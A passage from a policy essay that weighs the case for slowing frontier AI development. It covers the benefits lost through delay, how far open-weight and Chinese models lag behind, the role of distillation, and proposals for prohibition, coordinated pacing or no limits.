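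Delay would also postpone the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, which is an invented figure, a year's delay would mean 10 million more deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so reducing the chance of human extinction by 0.12 percentage points, or about one in 800, would save the same number on average. The delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than that. People who think the risk is close to zero, or that a delay would not reduce it, can reasonably oppose one.

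Finally, a government can misuse the power to halt AI, for example by stopping a harmless model because it dislikes the company. Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases and internal training, but through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland also supports the power, but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

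Delaying a model's release is also risky, because its developers have access to it while everyone else waits. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret or privileged access to the most capable systems could use them against existing institutions, for example by persuading key decision-makers. An independent evaluator working inside the lab would make such misuse harder to hide.

### How far behind are the rivals?

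The most common objection to slowing down is that a less careful developer would take the lead. This risk depends on how far behind the rivals are.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available proprietary model to reach the same score on an index of benchmark results. The table below shows the results as of December 3, 2026.

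| Model | Score | Time since a proprietary model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best proprietary model) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | 177 days |

Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. It will keep growing by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the figure depends heavily on the date of calculation. Earlier open-weight models had similar gaps at release, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

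Other estimates are longer. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a gap of up to nine months. Part of the difference comes from the choice of test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing models from different years on one fixed set is a mistake. All of these figures leave out models that labs have not released, and American labs may be further ahead with those.

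The size of a lead limits how much extra time the leader can take without falling behind. Suppose the leader is 93 days ahead and the rival keeps going at full speed. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in 93 days. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up in 186 days, during which the leader makes 93 days' worth of progress. Either way, the leader has taken 93 days more than it would have needed at full speed, all at once in the first case and gradually in the second.

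Anthropic's six-week delay is well within this margin. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than even a nine-month lead, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The objection about Chinese rivals is therefore weak against a short delay but strong against a long one by American labs alone. Any single American lab's nearest rivals are other American labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both had new leading models on the market in November, so if one lab stopped on its own, another American lab would probably overtake it well before a Chinese one caught up.

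American labs may also be able to slow down for longer than their current lead suggests. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. Chinese labs have their own researchers, chips and data, but they also benefit from American progress through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

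Suppose a Chinese lab is 30 points behind on some index and gains 10 points a month, 6 from its own research and 4 from distilling American models. If American labs stopped improving, it would catch up in three months with distillation and in five without it. After catching up, it would have no better models to copy, so its progress would slow to 6 points a month. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if American labs got better at preventing distillation, they could slow down for longer without losing their lead.

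Racing also has security risks. Chan and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion might let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that fear of this could lead its rivals to attack first.

### Prohibit it, pace it or carry on

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio both signed it. In 2023 the institute had asked only for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

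The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, and it would allow work on less capable AI to continue. But regulators would need to decide in advance which systems might become superintelligent, and people do not agree on where superintelligence begins. A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, but it would become less effective as algorithms improved. If training efficiency rises 6.3-fold a year, the same amount of computing power will achieve in two years what would take about 40 times as much today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research into better algorithms.

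Olle Häggström, a critic of the leading labs, also wants them to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's measures to slowing to 85. As an optimistic case, he supposes there will be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

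Supporters of coordinated pacing want development to continue, but only as fast as safety work allows. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each lab, as bank supervisors sometimes do at banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

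A board can commit its company to the evaluators without its competitors' agreement. Agreeing with competitors to slow down is harder, because some of these agreements may be illegal without government support. The board could still announce that the company would accept a specified limit if named competitors did too and auditors confirmed it. If the competitors refused, the company would lose very little by having made the offer.

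Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Lifland wants to go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American labs would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland would also rather limit the total computing power labs use for AI research than block particular models. OpenAI's experience in August supports this, since a limit on the total would have prevented the work from moving to other models.

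Opponents of limits have different reasons. Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up, which would make a deliberate slowdown unnecessary. President Trump objects on competitive grounds. The day after OpenAI announced its September pause, Condon reported Trump's view that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot." But a large lead would also make it easier to slow down without falling behind, and the argument for refusing any delay would be stronger if the lead were small. That same week, Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. This could help with an agreed halt but does not commit either country to one.
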